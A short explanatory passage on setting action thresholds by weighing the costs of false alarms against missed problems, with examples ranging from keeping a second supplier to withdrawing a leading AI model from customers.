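Guarding against false alarms makes it easier to miss a real dependency, and vice versa. How likely a problem must be before acting depends on what each mistake would cost. If acting on a false alarm would waste $1 billion and ignoring a real problem would cost $20 billion, acting makes sense when the chance of a real problem exceeds about 5%. If both mistakes would cost the same, the threshold is 50%. Keeping a second supplier is often cheap enough to justify on a small risk. Withdrawing a leading model from customers worldwide costs far more and needs much stronger evidence.
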